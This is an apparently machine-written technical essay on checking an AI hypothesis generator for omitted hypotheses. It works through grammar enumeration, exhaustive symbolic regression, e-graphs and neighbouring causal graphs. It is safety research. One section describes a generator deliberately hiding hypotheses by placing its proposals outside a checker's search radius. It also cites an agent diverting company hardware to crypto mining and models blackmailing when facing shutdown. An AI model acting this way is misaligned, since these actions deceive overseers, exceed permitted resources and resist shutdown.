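# Enumerating hypotheses in a formal grammar to find the ones a generator left out

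## What an omitted hypothesis is and how a program can look for one

Scientists explain data by proposing hypotheses and judging how well each one fits. AI systems that help with science or assess risks can do much the same, and separate components can do the two jobs. A *generator*, which may be a language model, a search algorithm or a person, proposes the hypotheses. An *estimator* assigns probabilities or scores to those hypotheses and to the questions people ask it. An *omitted hypothesis* is one that fits the evidence well enough to matter but that the generator did not propose.

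Omissions are hard to notice because the output doesn't show what is missing. They are easier to find when hypotheses must be written in a restricted formal language, such as equations built from a fixed list of operations, causal diagrams over a fixed list of variables, or small programs that describe random processes that generate data. An ordinary program can then list other hypotheses the language allows, score each against the same data, and report the good ones that the generator left out. The component techniques are established in symbolic regression (fitting formulas to data), causal discovery and statistical modelling, but applying them to an AI system's theories for safety purposes is still a proposal.

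### A free generator and a neutral estimator

The case for such a check starts with a design by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI", a system that understands the world but has no goals for it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide the system into an estimator, which outputs only probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses, arguments and causal claims. During training, the estimator gets no feedback on the real-world effects of its predictions, so it has no basis for learning to prefer one outcome over another.

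The generator need not meet that standard. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments without doing harm, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in theoretical computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. They also want the hypotheses to be causal models whose variables have natural-language names, so that people can inspect them. Predictions have to go through that causal structure, which they expect will make goals harder to hide.

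The comparison with proofs does not fully hold for omissions. A verifier rejects a bad proof and does not accept a claim that comes with no proof, so a prover gains nothing by withholding one. But an omission can mislead an estimator that averages over hypotheses. Suppose a generator supplies three theories on which an action is safe and leaves out a fourth on which it is dangerous. Even if every probability the estimator assigns to the three theories is correct, its average estimate of the danger will be too low because the fourth is missing.

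One reply draws on *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which calls the estimator the Predictor and the generator the Explainer. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement has when every causal model in a very large class is weighted by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over a small set of statements that the Explainer proposes. The direct answer need not depend on those proposals, so a large gap between the two answers would be a warning that the proposals miss something, though it would not show what.

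The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the direct answer. Bengio and colleagues liken that answer to fast, intuitive thinking and say it may be incoherent and brittle on inputs unlike the training data, which is where an unfamiliar theory is most likely to matter. They assume, but do not prove, that the Predictor converges on the posterior as training goes on. The Explainer also influences that training, because it selects the unobserved statements the Predictor is trained on. When a query involves a record of somebody asserting a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its candidates. This rule prevents one kind of omission, but the Explainer can still omit any theory that nobody has written down. The more strictly a deployment requires predictions to go through the inspectable causal models, the less the direct answer can help.

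Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, concedes that the system may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. He claims only that, with enough data and computation, users can trust a confident answer of "true" or "false" and should hold back when the answer is uncertain. This rule is sensible when an estimator fails by not giving a confident answer. But omitting a hypothesis can make it confidently give a probability that is too low, and a user following the rule would trust that number.

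### How far an omission can move the answer

Let m be the share of the full posterior probability that the proposed hypotheses hold between them. Let A be the answer averaged over the proposals alone, with their weights rescaled to add up to one, and B the answer averaged over the omitted hypotheses. The full answer is then

P = m × A + (1 − m) × B.

A system that assumes its proposals are the only possible hypotheses reports A. Its error is P − A, which equals (1 − m) × (B − A). Since A and B are both probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so the error is at most 1 − m.

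Suppose m = 0.7 and the question is whether an action will cause harm. The chance is 2% under the proposals and 60% under the omitted hypotheses. The full answer is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.014 + 0.18 = 0.194, or 19.4%, but the system reports 2%. The error of 17.4 percentage points is well within the bound of 30, but it would reverse many decisions. For example, a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this one. Small omissions can also matter when the stakes are high. With m = 0.98, the error can reach two percentage points, which is twenty times a tolerance of one in a thousand.

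An estimator can reduce the error from an omitted theory by reserving some probability for "none of these". In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies their truth values, so the average includes cases in which every proposed theory is false. If the Predictor gives those cases their correct probability of 0.3 and estimates a 50% chance of harm in them, the answer becomes 16.4%, three points too low. A perfect estimate would remove the error entirely. But the estimator has to make this estimate without a theory, by the same intuitive route that its designers call brittle.

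The proposals alone are not enough to calculate m, because it depends on the weight of the hypotheses they leave out. Finding that weight requires searching for those hypotheses.

### Grammar, enumeration and score

Suppose an engineer wants a rule for when a pump fails, and has a daily log of whether the weather was hot, whether it was wet, and whether the pump had an old bearing. A *grammar* is a finite set of rules that defines which hypotheses can be written. The grammar here allows a single condition, or two conditions joined by "and" or "or". The cap of two conditions is the *size limit*, without which hypotheses could grow forever and the list would be infinite. *Enumeration* means using a program to list every expression the grammar allows within the limit. Here there are 21: three single conditions, nine pairs with "and", and nine pairs with "or".

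Many of the 21 mean the same thing. "Hot and wet" and "wet and hot" are one rule, and "hot and hot" is just "hot". A *canonical form* is one agreed way of writing all expressions that share a meaning, for instance with the conditions in alphabetical order and repeats removed. Rewriting the list this way leaves nine distinct rules. Equivalent expressions are harder to identify in richer languages. Bengio and colleagues note that many different programs can implement one causal model, and that equivalence between programs can be subtle enough that their system has to learn it. Their formalism also contains models that are written differently but that nothing can tell apart, such as one in which a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds and one in which the causation is reversed.

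The program then gives each distinct rule a *score*, a number for how well the rule fits the data, usually with a deduction for complexity. Suppose the pump failed on every hot day in the log and on no other day. The bearing was old on all the hot days and some of the cool ones. Some hot days were dry, and no cool day was wet. Three of the nine rules match the whole log: "hot", "hot and old", and "hot or wet". If the generator proposed only "hot" and "hot and old", then "hot or wet" is an omitted hypothesis.

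The forecast for tomorrow is cool and wet. Both proposed rules predict a working pump, and the omitted rule predicts a failure. If each extra condition halves a rule's prior weight, the three rules have weights of 1, ½ and ½, and the proposals hold m = 0.75 of the total. The probability of failure is zero using only the proposals and 25% using all three rules, so the error here equals its upper bound. No one could have detected this error from the log, because the rules disagree only about cool, wet days and the log contains none.

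For many realistic grammars, the full list of hypotheses is too long to compute. A program can instead list only *nearby variants*, the hypotheses it can reach from a proposed one in a small number of allowed edits. The *radius* is the maximum number of edits. If one edit can add or remove a condition, replace one condition with another, or switch "and" and "or", then "hot or wet" is one edit away from "hot" and two away from "hot and old". The search covers only hypotheses within the radius of a proposal, so if the generator had proposed only "hot and old", a search with a radius of one would have missed "hot or wet", the rule that mattered.

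### The check in five steps

Put together, the check runs as follows.

1. Fix the grammar, and with it the size limit or the radius. Someone other than the generator should do this, because the grammar settles what can count as an omission.
2. List the variants: everything within the size limit, or everything within the radius of some proposal.
3. Remove duplicates by rewriting each item in canonical form. The proposals need the same treatment, or the program will report as missing a hypothesis that the generator proposed in other words.
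4. Score what remains, on the same data and by the same rule as the proposals.
5. Report every candidate that scores above a threshold and is absent from the proposals.

The user should set the threshold before anyone sees the scores. If lower scores are better, the comparison with the threshold is reversed. Anyone who reruns the check with the same inputs, grammar, threshold and scoring rule should get the same report, provided the scoring is repeatable. The estimator can then include the reported hypotheses in its average and answer the question again.

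If the fifth step reports nothing, no unproposed hypothesis in the listed set scores above the threshold. The check does not cover hypotheses outside the grammar. The pump engineer's list, for example, included no rules with three conditions and no rules about voltage, which the log does not record. The result also depends on the data and the scoring rule. With a larger deduction for complexity, "hot or wet" might have scored below the threshold.

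Applying a threshold to each hypothesis separately can also miss a large error, because the error depends on the total weight of the omitted hypotheses. If thirty omitted hypotheses each hold 1% of the posterior probability, a threshold of 2% flags none of them, yet together they hold 30%, as much as in the worked example above. A careful check therefore also adds up the weight of every unproposed hypothesis. If the scores are proportional to posterior probability and the list covers the whole grammar up to the size limit, this sum gives m exactly for the hypotheses on the list. A partial list gives only an upper limit on m, because each further omission found lowers m. So a search among nearby variants can show that the proposals are inadequate, but not that they are adequate.

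### Accidental and deliberate omission

Many omissions can occur without a motive. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a language model that proposes hypotheses as a sampler. Pretraining on scientific literature gives the model an implicit distribution over which relationships are likely to hold, and each prompt draws from it. On this view, a hypothesis with low prior plausibility will seldom come up, however well it would fit the data. In the same design, the generator is also told what the testing component can evaluate so that it proposes only hypotheses that component can test, which narrows the range further. The paper calls exhaustive enumeration of its hypothesis space infeasible. That is surely right for open-ended hypotheses, which is why the check needs a restricted grammar and a size limit.

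To omit a hypothesis deliberately, a generator would need a stake in the answer. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term implicit agency for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified. It traces this behaviour to training the model to imitate text by people who pursue goals, and to reinforcement learning that pushes the model to act as a coherent agent. Its examples include an AI agent at Alibaba that diverted company hardware to mining cryptocurrency, and several models that resorted to blackmail in a staged test when they faced shutdown. None of its examples involves a generator that held back a hypothesis, so deliberate omission is for now an extrapolation from other kinds of misbehaviour.

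The check works from the proposals, the grammar and the data, so it reports the same gap in the same way whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. Nobody has to establish what a neural network intended before correcting its list. For the same reason, a single flagged hypothesis is no evidence of bad intent. A long record of flags might be, because accidental gaps should cluster among unusual or complicated hypotheses, and deliberate ones among those that would have changed the answer.

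The check can be less reliable when a generator omits hypotheses on purpose rather than by accident, because the generator can then adapt to the search. If it knows the search radius, it can place its proposals far from the hypotheses it is hiding. Full enumeration prevents this, but the generator can still hide hypotheses that the grammar cannot express.

No published system appears to run this check on a theory generator in a safety-critical role. The closest work is *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that gives language models problems for which a program can list every valid hypothesis. The problems involve causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures and Boolean models of gene interaction. The benchmark measures how many of the valid hypotheses a model recovers, and the results show that coverage can fall as the list grows even while the individual proposals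 stay valid. The program does the listing and comparison that the check requires, but its purpose is to grade the models. Returning the missing hypotheses to an estimator, so that they can change an answer, would be a further step.

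## Equations: listing every formula up to a size limit

The pump engineer's rules combined three yes-or-no conditions, so the full list was short. There are infinitely many formulas, because a formula can contain any real number and be any length. Researchers in symbolic regression make the list finite by capping the length and writing a placeholder wherever a number belongs. They then fit the numbers to the data to find the best formula for a dataset. The check would use the same list to audit formulas from another source.

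### A grammar for formulas

Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, use a grammar with one replaceable symbol, E for "expression", and eight ways to replace it:

E → x | p | inv(E) | powabs(E, E) | (E + E) | (E − E) | E × E | E ÷ E

The vertical bars separate the alternatives. The letter x is the input variable, and p is a placeholder for a number, which can differ from one p to the next. inv(a) means 1/a, and powabs(a, b) means |a| raised to the power b. The grammar is *context-free*, which means a rule can replace an E regardless of the symbols around it.

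To write a straight line, a program starts from E and replaces the leftmost E at each step:

E → (E + E) → (E × E + E) → (p × E + E) → (p × x + E) → (p × x + p)

A *derivation tree* records which rule replaced which E. Each rule in this grammar adds one operator, variable or parameter, so the tree has one node for each of these in the finished formula. The straight line has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, x and two parameters. A power law, p × |x|^p, also has five. Kronberger and colleagues measure a formula's length by its number of nodes and apply their size limit to that number.

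### Counting the trees

Let T(n) be the number of trees with exactly n nodes. A tree with one node is either x or p, so T(1) = 2. A larger tree has an operator at its root. If the operator is inv, the other n − 1 nodes form a single subtree, and there are T(n − 1) of those. If it is one of the five operators that take two arguments, the other n − 1 nodes split into a left subtree with i nodes and a right subtree with n − 1 − i. Adding up the possibilities gives

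T(n) = T(n − 1) + 5 × [the sum of T(i) × T(n − 1 − i) for i from 1 to n − 2].

With two nodes the sum is empty, so T(2) = T(1) = 2. The next values are

- T(3) = 2 + 5 × (2 × 2) = 22
- T(4) = 22 + 5 × (2 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 62
- T(5) = 62 + 5 × (2 × 22 + 2 × 2 + 22 × 2) = 522

The same calculation carries on to any length.

| Nodes | Trees of exactly this size | Trees up to this size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 522 | 610 |
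| 6 | 2,202 | 2,812 |
| 7 | 16,302 | 19,114 |
| 8 | 84,422 | 103,536 |
| 9 | 588,562 | 692,098 |
| 10 | 3,411,122 | 4,103,220 |
| 11 | 23,184,902 | 27,288,122 |
| 12 | 143,353,102 | 170,641,224 |

Raising the limit from 10 nodes to 12 multiplies the number of formulas by about 42. Using three input variables instead of one raises T(1) to 4 and increases the total for up to 10 nodes from 4.1 million to about 110 million.

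A computer can easily store four million trees. The number of different hypotheses is much smaller, because x + p and p + x count as separate trees, as do x and inv(inv(x)).

### Exhaustive Symbolic Regression

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) presents the standard program for listing and fitting every formula. The algorithm, ESR, uses almost the same operators as the grammar above, with an ordinary power in place of powabs. It builds the list in a different order, starting with the shapes of the trees.

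A shape gives the number of arguments each node takes: 0 for a variable or parameter, 1 for an operator like inv, and 2 for an operator like +. The program writes a shape as a list of these digits, starting at the root and following each left branch to its end before turning right. For example, [2, 1, 0, 0] is the shape of inv(x) + p. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible lists for four nodes, but only four are trees: [1, 1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 0, 0], [2, 0, 1, 0] and [2, 1, 0, 0]. The program only has to test 18 of the 81, because the root must take an argument and the last node cannot. It can also drop any list that begins with a complete smaller tree.

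Next, the program labels each shape in every possible way. The shape [1, 1, 1, 0] has two labellings, because the three operators must all be inv and the last node can be x or p. Each of the other three shapes has one operator with two arguments, one inv and two end nodes, which gives 5 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 20 labellings. The total is 2 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 62, which matches T(4).

The third stage removes duplicates. Some differ only in the order of their terms, and others are algebraic rearrangements, such as the factored and expanded forms of a polynomial. ESR finds many of these with SymPy, a software library for symbolic mathematics. Parameters create further duplicates, because the fitting stage can give them any value. The formulas p₀ + p₁x and p₁ + p₀x become the same line once fitted. So do exp(p) × x and p² × x if the best-fitting slope is positive. The formula p₀ + p₁ + x has one more parameter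 than it needs, so the program replaces it with p₀ + x. The program repeats these comparisons until it finds no new duplicates.

Bartlett and colleagues counted 5.2 million valid trees of up to ten nodes and reduced them to 134,234 unique functions. Their count is higher than the 4.1 million in the table, probably because ESR adds some alternative forms, such as 2x alongside x + x. Only 119,861 of the unique functions need fitting, because the rest contain no parameters.

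In the last stage, an optimiser searches for the parameter values that make the data most probable. A single search can get stuck at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so ESR runs up to 30 searches from random starting points and stops early once five have ended close to the best result so far. ESR is guaranteed to find the best formula within its limit only if this stage finds the best parameters. In a test on supernova data, the optimiser failed to settle on a value even for a formula that consisted of a single constant. A good formula with badly fitted parameters gets a poor score and stays out of the report, so the check can easily miss an omission when a fit fails. A careful implementation should mark formulas as unresolved if it could not fit them.

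Bartlett and colleagues also suggest using ESR for something close to the check. A user can run another search method on the same data and see whether it finds the best short formulas, which ESR identifies with certainty. If the method misses them, they argue, its longer formulas are unlikely to be trustworthy either. A complete list of short formulas can therefore help evaluate a generator even when its proposals are too long to appear on the list.

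### Equality graphs

SymPy compares formulas by simplifying each one and looking for a match, which is slow and misses many duplicates. Kronberger and colleagues replaced this step with an *equality graph*, or e-graph, a data structure that computer scientists developed for automated theorem proving.

*Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) gives the clearest account of e-graphs. An e-graph groups equal expressions into classes. If 2x and x + x are in one class, a larger expression such as √(2x) points to the whole class, so the graph also stores √(x + x) without a separate entry. A small graph can therefore hold very many equivalent formulas.

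The program fills the graph by applying *rewrite rules*, which are equalities between patterns, such as a + b = b + a and a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. In each round, it finds every place where a rule matches, adds the rewritten versions, and merges any classes that turn out to be equal. When another round would add nothing, the graph is *saturated* and contains every form that the rules can reach from the starting expression. The program can also replace any part that contains only parameters with a single parameter, since p can take any value that p₁ ÷ p₂ can.

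The program then extracts one canonical form from the class. Kronberger and colleagues take the expression with the fewest parameters, breaking ties by the fewest nodes and then by a fixed ordering of symbols. They convert the result into a short code called a hash, so looking up a formula takes almost no time. When a generator proposes a formula, the program can replace the proposal's numbers with placeholders, extract its canonical form in the same way, and mark that entry on the list as proposed.

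Their program removes duplicates while building the list. It keeps a queue of unfinished formulas, and whenever two are equivalent, it drops one and everything that would have grown from it. The final list has 80,407 unique expressions of at most ten nodes and 1,083,803 of at most twelve. Dividing the tree counts from the recurrence by these totals gives about 51 trees per unique expression at ten nodes and about 157 at twelve, so duplicates make up a growing share of the trees as the limit rises.

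The ten-node list is 40% shorter than ESR's list of 134,234 formulas. The lists aren't strictly comparable because the two programs treat powers of negative numbers differently, but much of the gap is probably duplicates that ESR did not recognise. Bartlett and colleagues say their procedure cannot identify every duplicate. They needed only to reduce the number of formulas to fit, and the only harm in fitting a duplicate is the extra time it takes.

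### Missed duplicates and false merges

The check is less forgiving, because it uses the list to measure how much a generator left out. Saturating a graph can take too long, since some rules can expand an expression forever, so programs usually stop after a fixed number of rounds. The results of Kronberger and colleagues show the effect. On measurements of water flowing through rough pipes, their five best formulas of ten nodes include

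p₁ ÷ (1/(p₂ + x) − p₃^x) and p₁ ÷ (1/(p₂ − x) + p₃^x).

Reversing the signs of p₁ and p₂ turns one formula into the other, and the two have exactly the same error on the data. Another pair among the five is also a duplicate, which leaves three different functions.

Besides causing a false report of an omission, such a duplicate would distort the estimator's average by giving a hypothesis extra weight just because the grammar can write it in more ways. Suppose two formulas deserve equal weight, and only one predicts a failure. The probability of failure is then 50%. If the other formula is listed twice and each copy receives the full weight, the answer drops to 33%.

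Merging two formulas that differ is worse, because one disappears from the list and the output doesn't show that it was ever there. For example, rewriting √(x²) as x is correct when x is positive, but when x is negative, √(x²) equals −x. If all the data have positive x, both formulas fit equally well, and a program that merged them would hide their different predictions for negative x.

The same thing happens if a program merges formulas because they fit the data equally well. Kronberger and colleagues note that earlier work on symbolic regression usually detected duplicates this way. In the pump example, merging by fit would have deleted either "hot" or "hot or wet", even though they make different predictions for cool, wet days. The program has to detect duplicates by comparing what the formulas mean, and use the data only to score them.

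*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, cites a 1968 result that the equivalence of two expressions is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair. The benchmark instead evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points across a wide range and checks whether the values agree. In the paper's tests, this numerical comparison gave the same recovery rates as symbolic algebra and was several orders of magnitude faster.

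ERBench treats two formulas as equivalent if they differ only by a constant offset or a constant factor. That is reasonable for deciding whether a program has recovered the right kind of law, but the check would need a stricter definition, because a formula that predicts twice the dose or twice the load is a different hypothesis. The range of the test points also matters. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that slightly noisy data cannot separate x² from x² + log x when x is large, so the check would merge the two if it used test points only from that region and a tolerance as wide as the noise.

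Before scoring, it makes sense to merge formulas using only rules that are certainly valid, even if this leaves a longer list, because missed duplicates are visible in the list and false merges are not. After scoring, the program can apply the stricter numerical comparison to the few dozen formulas that scored well, and a person can inspect those that remain.

Merging equivalent formulas, even correctly, can discard the one with the shortest description. The formulas px and x/p describe the same set of lines and fit any data equally well, but one may have a shorter description under a score that counts both the symbols and the precision of each number. ESR therefore fits each function once and applies the result to every equivalent formula, so that the score can use the shortest description.

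### Grammars designed to avoid duplicates

Another approach is to write the grammar so that it seldom produces duplicates. In *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search*, Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2021) allow only one of the two equivalent forms in many algebraic identities. Their grammar can produce xy + xz but not x(y + z), and eˣ × eʸ but not eˣ⁺ʸ. They also exclude nested functions such as the logarithm of a sine, which they consider too complicated for practical use.

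A context-free grammar can't remove all duplicates in this way. If a rule lets each factor in a product be x or y, the grammar generates both xy and yx. To prevent yx, the rule for the second factor would have to depend on the first factor, but a context-free rule applies regardless of what surrounds it. Kammerer and colleagues catch these cases afterwards by sorting the parts of each sum and product into a fixed order before computing a hash.

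Morales and Ekárt (2026), in *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation*, aim to generate the canonical form of each skeleton exactly once, where a skeleton is a formula with placeholders for its numbers. Their skeletons are sums of products, and each factor is a linear expression, a polynomial, or a function such as sine applied to another sum of products. They allow at most two such functions in a formula, nested at most two deep, and obtain 71,027 skeletons in one variable. Because the grammar alone does not prevent duplicates, the program also simplifies each candidate with SymPy, sorts its terms and checks it against a stored set.

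Morales and Ekárt applied their canonical form to two existing collections of random formulas for symbolic regression to show how much repetition it removes. One collection of 10 million formulas contained 128,514 different skeletons, and another of 1.65 million, from Morales's earlier work, contained 664. Random sampling evidently covers a grammar poorly.

Those low counts also depend on how much the canonical form merges. Morales and Ekárt put a special case in the same class as the general form that includes it, and they represent every polynomial by one symbol. They want varied training data and choose a degree at random later. In the check, this would be a false merge, because a generator that proposed a quadratic would get credit for every other polynomial, even though x² is 100 at x = 10 and x⁵ is 100,000. A program that audits proposals with these skeletons would first have to split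 the polynomial class by degree.

The grammar also excludes exponents that depend on x. Morales and Ekárt defend this as standard scientific practice, but the formula that ESR ranked highest on its supernova data was a constant times xˣ.

### The cost of a complete list

Listing the formulas used to take a large part of the computing time. Bartlett and colleagues needed 46 minutes on 196 processor cores, or about 150 core-hours, to generate the trees and remove duplicates for ten nodes. Kronberger and colleagues listed everything up to twelve nodes in 5 to 10 hours on one core of a desktop computer. The hardware differs, but an improvement that large must come mainly from the better algorithm.

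Fitting the parameters now takes most of the computing time. For a dataset on the motion of galaxies, Kronberger and colleagues spent about five days on 320 cores fitting them, or roughly 38,000 core-hours. If that time covered all of the million or so expressions, each took about two core-minutes. They allowed up to 340 random restarts for each formula and up to five minutes for each restart. Most of the computation went on formulas that nobody would choose. On the pipe data, only a tenth of the expressions had a lower error than a constant. A quick first fit could discard the worst formulas, but it might also discard a good one whose best parameters are hard to find.

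The list of formulas depends only on the grammar and the size limit, so once it has been generated, anyone can reuse it for new data. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, estimates that starting from a published list more than halves the running time. Fitting is easy to split among many computers because each formula is a separate problem, but duplicate removal is harder to split because it requires comparing formulas with one another.

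Desmond gives ten nodes as the typical limit, with a full run taking about 200 core-hours, and expects that even far more computing power would add no more than about one node. This is because each extra node multiplies the time needed to generate the list by about 1.5 times the number of symbols in the grammar, according to timings by Bartlett and colleagues. With eight symbols the factor is about 12, so a computer ten times as fast would not quite reach the next node in the same time.

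In practice, a complete list covers formulas in one variable up to about 10 to 12 nodes. That is enough for a good deal of physics. Newton's gravitational potential needs three nodes, and the usual formula for the density of dark matter around a galaxy needs nine. Bartlett and colleagues found the best trade-off between fit and simplicity at five nodes on both of their cosmological datasets. But the limit can exclude much better fits. On the pipe data, the best formula with up to twelve nodes has a mean squared error of 0.00146, little more than half the 0.00270 of the best formula with up to ten.

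### Attempts to go further

In 2026, Kahlmeyer and colleagues still described plain enumeration as restricted to "impractically small expressions" and reviewed several ways to extend it. One is to search for a substitution that replaces several variables with one, such as the ratio of two quantities. Another is to add variables that stand for short expressions, so that a long formula can be written as a short one. UDFS, an enumeration program that Kahlmeyer and other researchers published in 2024, recovered all 40 physics formulas in one test from as few as five data points per variable.

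Graphics processors can score formulas much faster than ordinary processors. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering physical laws with parallel combinatorial tree search*, use them to evaluate hundreds of millions of candidates within seconds. Their program starts from a small set of base expressions and combines them in every way that a few layers of operators allow. It computes a shared part such as x₁ + x₂ once and reuses the result in every formula that contains it. It also masks out duplicates to save memory.

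That search is exhaustive only for the base expressions it starts from, and a heuristic search chooses those, often the same kind of evolutionary algorithm that a generator might use. If the generator and the checker both tend to miss a certain kind of formula, the check won't reveal the omission. The program also scores candidates with trial constants and properly fits the coefficients of only the most promising, so it could reject a formula that needs an unusual constant before fitting it. The search is a powerful way to find omissions, but finding none would be weaker evidence that nothing was left out than finding none with a complete list.

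Fitting is harder to move to graphics processors. *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) explains that these chips are poorly suited to fitting formulas one at a time, because formulas have different numbers of constants and moving data back and forth for each one uses up the time saved. The paper argues for fitting formulas in large batches instead. It is about evolutionary search, but a complete list is an even larger batch, and fitting is now the step that takes the most time.

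None of this removes the exponential growth. The longest formula in a widely used set of physics test problems has 40 nodes. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that formula's tree, not counting trees of other shapes. At a billion formulas a second, checking them all would take more than four million billion years.

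For proposals of that size, the check has to be limited to nearby variants. In the grammar of Kronberger and colleagues, a formula with nine two-argument operators and ten end nodes, 19 nodes in all, can be labeled in 5⁹ × 2¹⁰ ways, or exactly two billion, without changing its shape. But each operator has four possible replacements and each end node has one, so only 46 formulas differ from the original by one label, and 1,027 differ by one or two. At two minutes each, a program could fit all 1,027 in about a day and a half on a single core.

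De Franca and Kronberger have already built much of the software for such a search. Their program, SymRegg, starts with a random formula and looks for the best fit by repeatedly altering or combining formulas it has already tried. It uses an e-graph to check whether each result, or a known equivalent, has come up before. It doesn't list every neighbour of a given formula. Starting from a generator's proposal and listing every formula within a fixed edit distance would be a new use of the same tools.

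## Causal graphs: editing a proposal to find its neighbours

At about eight variables, there are too many possible causal graphs for a program to list. It therefore needs nearby variants of a proposed graph much sooner than it does with formulas, where it can list all the short ones and needs variants only for the long ones. Editing a causal graph is simpler than editing a formula, though, because only the arrows can change.

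### Graphs as a hypothesis language

A *directed acyclic graph* (DAG) is a causal diagram made of variables and arrows. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B. "Acyclic" means no path of arrows returns to its start, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

Suppose a large survey records people's stress (A), poor sleep (B), overeating (C) and weight gain (D). A generator proposes the chain A→B→C→D, in which stress disturbs sleep, poor sleep leads people to overeat, and overeating makes them gain weight. The grammar allows 543 DAGs on these four variables. Each of the six pairs of variables can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and 186 of these are excluded because they contain a loop.

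OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 25 DAGs for three variables, 543 for four, 29,281 for five and 3,781,503 for six. "Labeled" means that the variables have names, so A→B and B→A count as different graphs. If a(n) is the number of DAGs on n variables and a(0) = 1, then

a(n) = [the sum of (−1)^(k+1) × choose(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k) for k from 1 to n],

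where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k variables out of n. Each term picks k variables to have no incoming arrows, allows any set of arrows from them to the other variables, and puts a smaller DAG on those others. The alternating signs correct for graphs that the sum would otherwise count more than once. For four variables, the formula gives 4 × 8 × 25 − 6 × 16 × 3 + 4 × 8 × 1 − 1 = 543.

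At a million graphs a second, a program would need about four seconds to list every graph with six variables, nine days for eight, and more than 130,000 years for ten. Allowing at most three arrows into any variable leaves 2,556,342 of the six-variable graphs, according to OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes* (2026). With ten variables, this cap shortens the list by a factor of about 130, but the program would still run for a thousand years.

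### Edits, distance and radius

One edit adds, deletes or reverses a single arrow, and the result must still be acyclic. Researchers usually measure the difference between two causal graphs by the *structural Hamming distance*. *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* (2019) describes it as the minimum number of additions, deletions and reversals that turn one graph into the other. In *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, Peters and Bühlmann (2013) define the Hamming distance as the number of pairs of variables that the two graphs connect differently.

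For DAGs these definitions agree, and the ban on loops never makes the route longer. A program can delete the unwanted arrows, reverse those that point the wrong way, and then add the missing ones. Some order of reversals always avoids a loop. So a program that starts from a proposal and repeats single edits up to the radius will find every DAG within that distance.

The user has to state how many edits a reversal counts as. *Kernel-based independence tests for causal structure learning on functional data* (2023) adds 2 to the distance for each reversed arrow, because it counts a reversal as one arrow lost and another gained. Under that convention, a check with a radius of one would list no reversals. Here a reversal counts as one edit.

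Each pair of variables can change in two ways, so a graph on n variables has at most n(n − 1) neighbours one edit away. That is 12 for four variables and 90 for ten, which a program can score easily. These neighbours are a very small share of the full list of graphs.

### The neighbours of a four-variable chain

The proposed chain A→B→C→D has nine neighbours:

- Three deletions. Removing A→B, B→C or C→D splits the variables into two unconnected groups.
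- Three reversals. These give A←B→C→D, A→B←C→D and A→B→C←D.
- Three additions. The new arrow can be A→C, A→D or B→D. The opposite arrows would each close a loop. For example, C→A would complete the loop A→B→C→A.

Suppose the survey is very large and its data look exactly as the chain implies. The three deletions then fit badly, because each implies that some variables are unrelated when the data show a connection. A→B←C→D also fits badly, because it implies that stress and overeating are unrelated. So does A→B→C←D, because it implies that weight gain is unrelated to both stress and sleep. The additions fit as well as the chain, but each contains an unnecessary arrow, so a score that penalises complexity ranks them lower. In the remaining neighbour, A←B→C→D, poor sleep causes both stress and overeating. This graph fits exactly as well as the proposal and is no more complicated.

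More survey data would not separate the two graphs, because both imply that stress and overeating are associated in the population but not among people who sleep equally badly. Statisticians call this a *conditional independence*, meaning that once B is known, A carries no further information about C. A *Markov equivalence class* is the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. Wahl and Runge (2024) note in *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* that some methods can tell members of a class apart by assuming a particular kind of equation or noise. Without such assumptions, observational data can identify the class but not which graph in it is correct.

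*Efficient Enumeration of Markov Equivalent DAGs* (Wienöbst, Luttermann and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule from 1990 to test for equivalence. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*. In a v-structure, two variables with no arrow between them both point to a third, as in A→B←C. This produces a distinctive pattern in the data. If stress and overeating were unrelated but both disturbed sleep, they would be related among poor sleepers, because poor sleepers without stress would be more likely to overeat than those with it.

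The chain has no v-structure, so no two arrows may meet in any graph equivalent to it. Every arrow must then lead away from a single starting variable, and there are four choices for that variable:

- A→B→C→D, the proposal
- A←B→C→D, one reversal away
- A←B←C→D, two reversals away
- A←B←C←D, three reversals away

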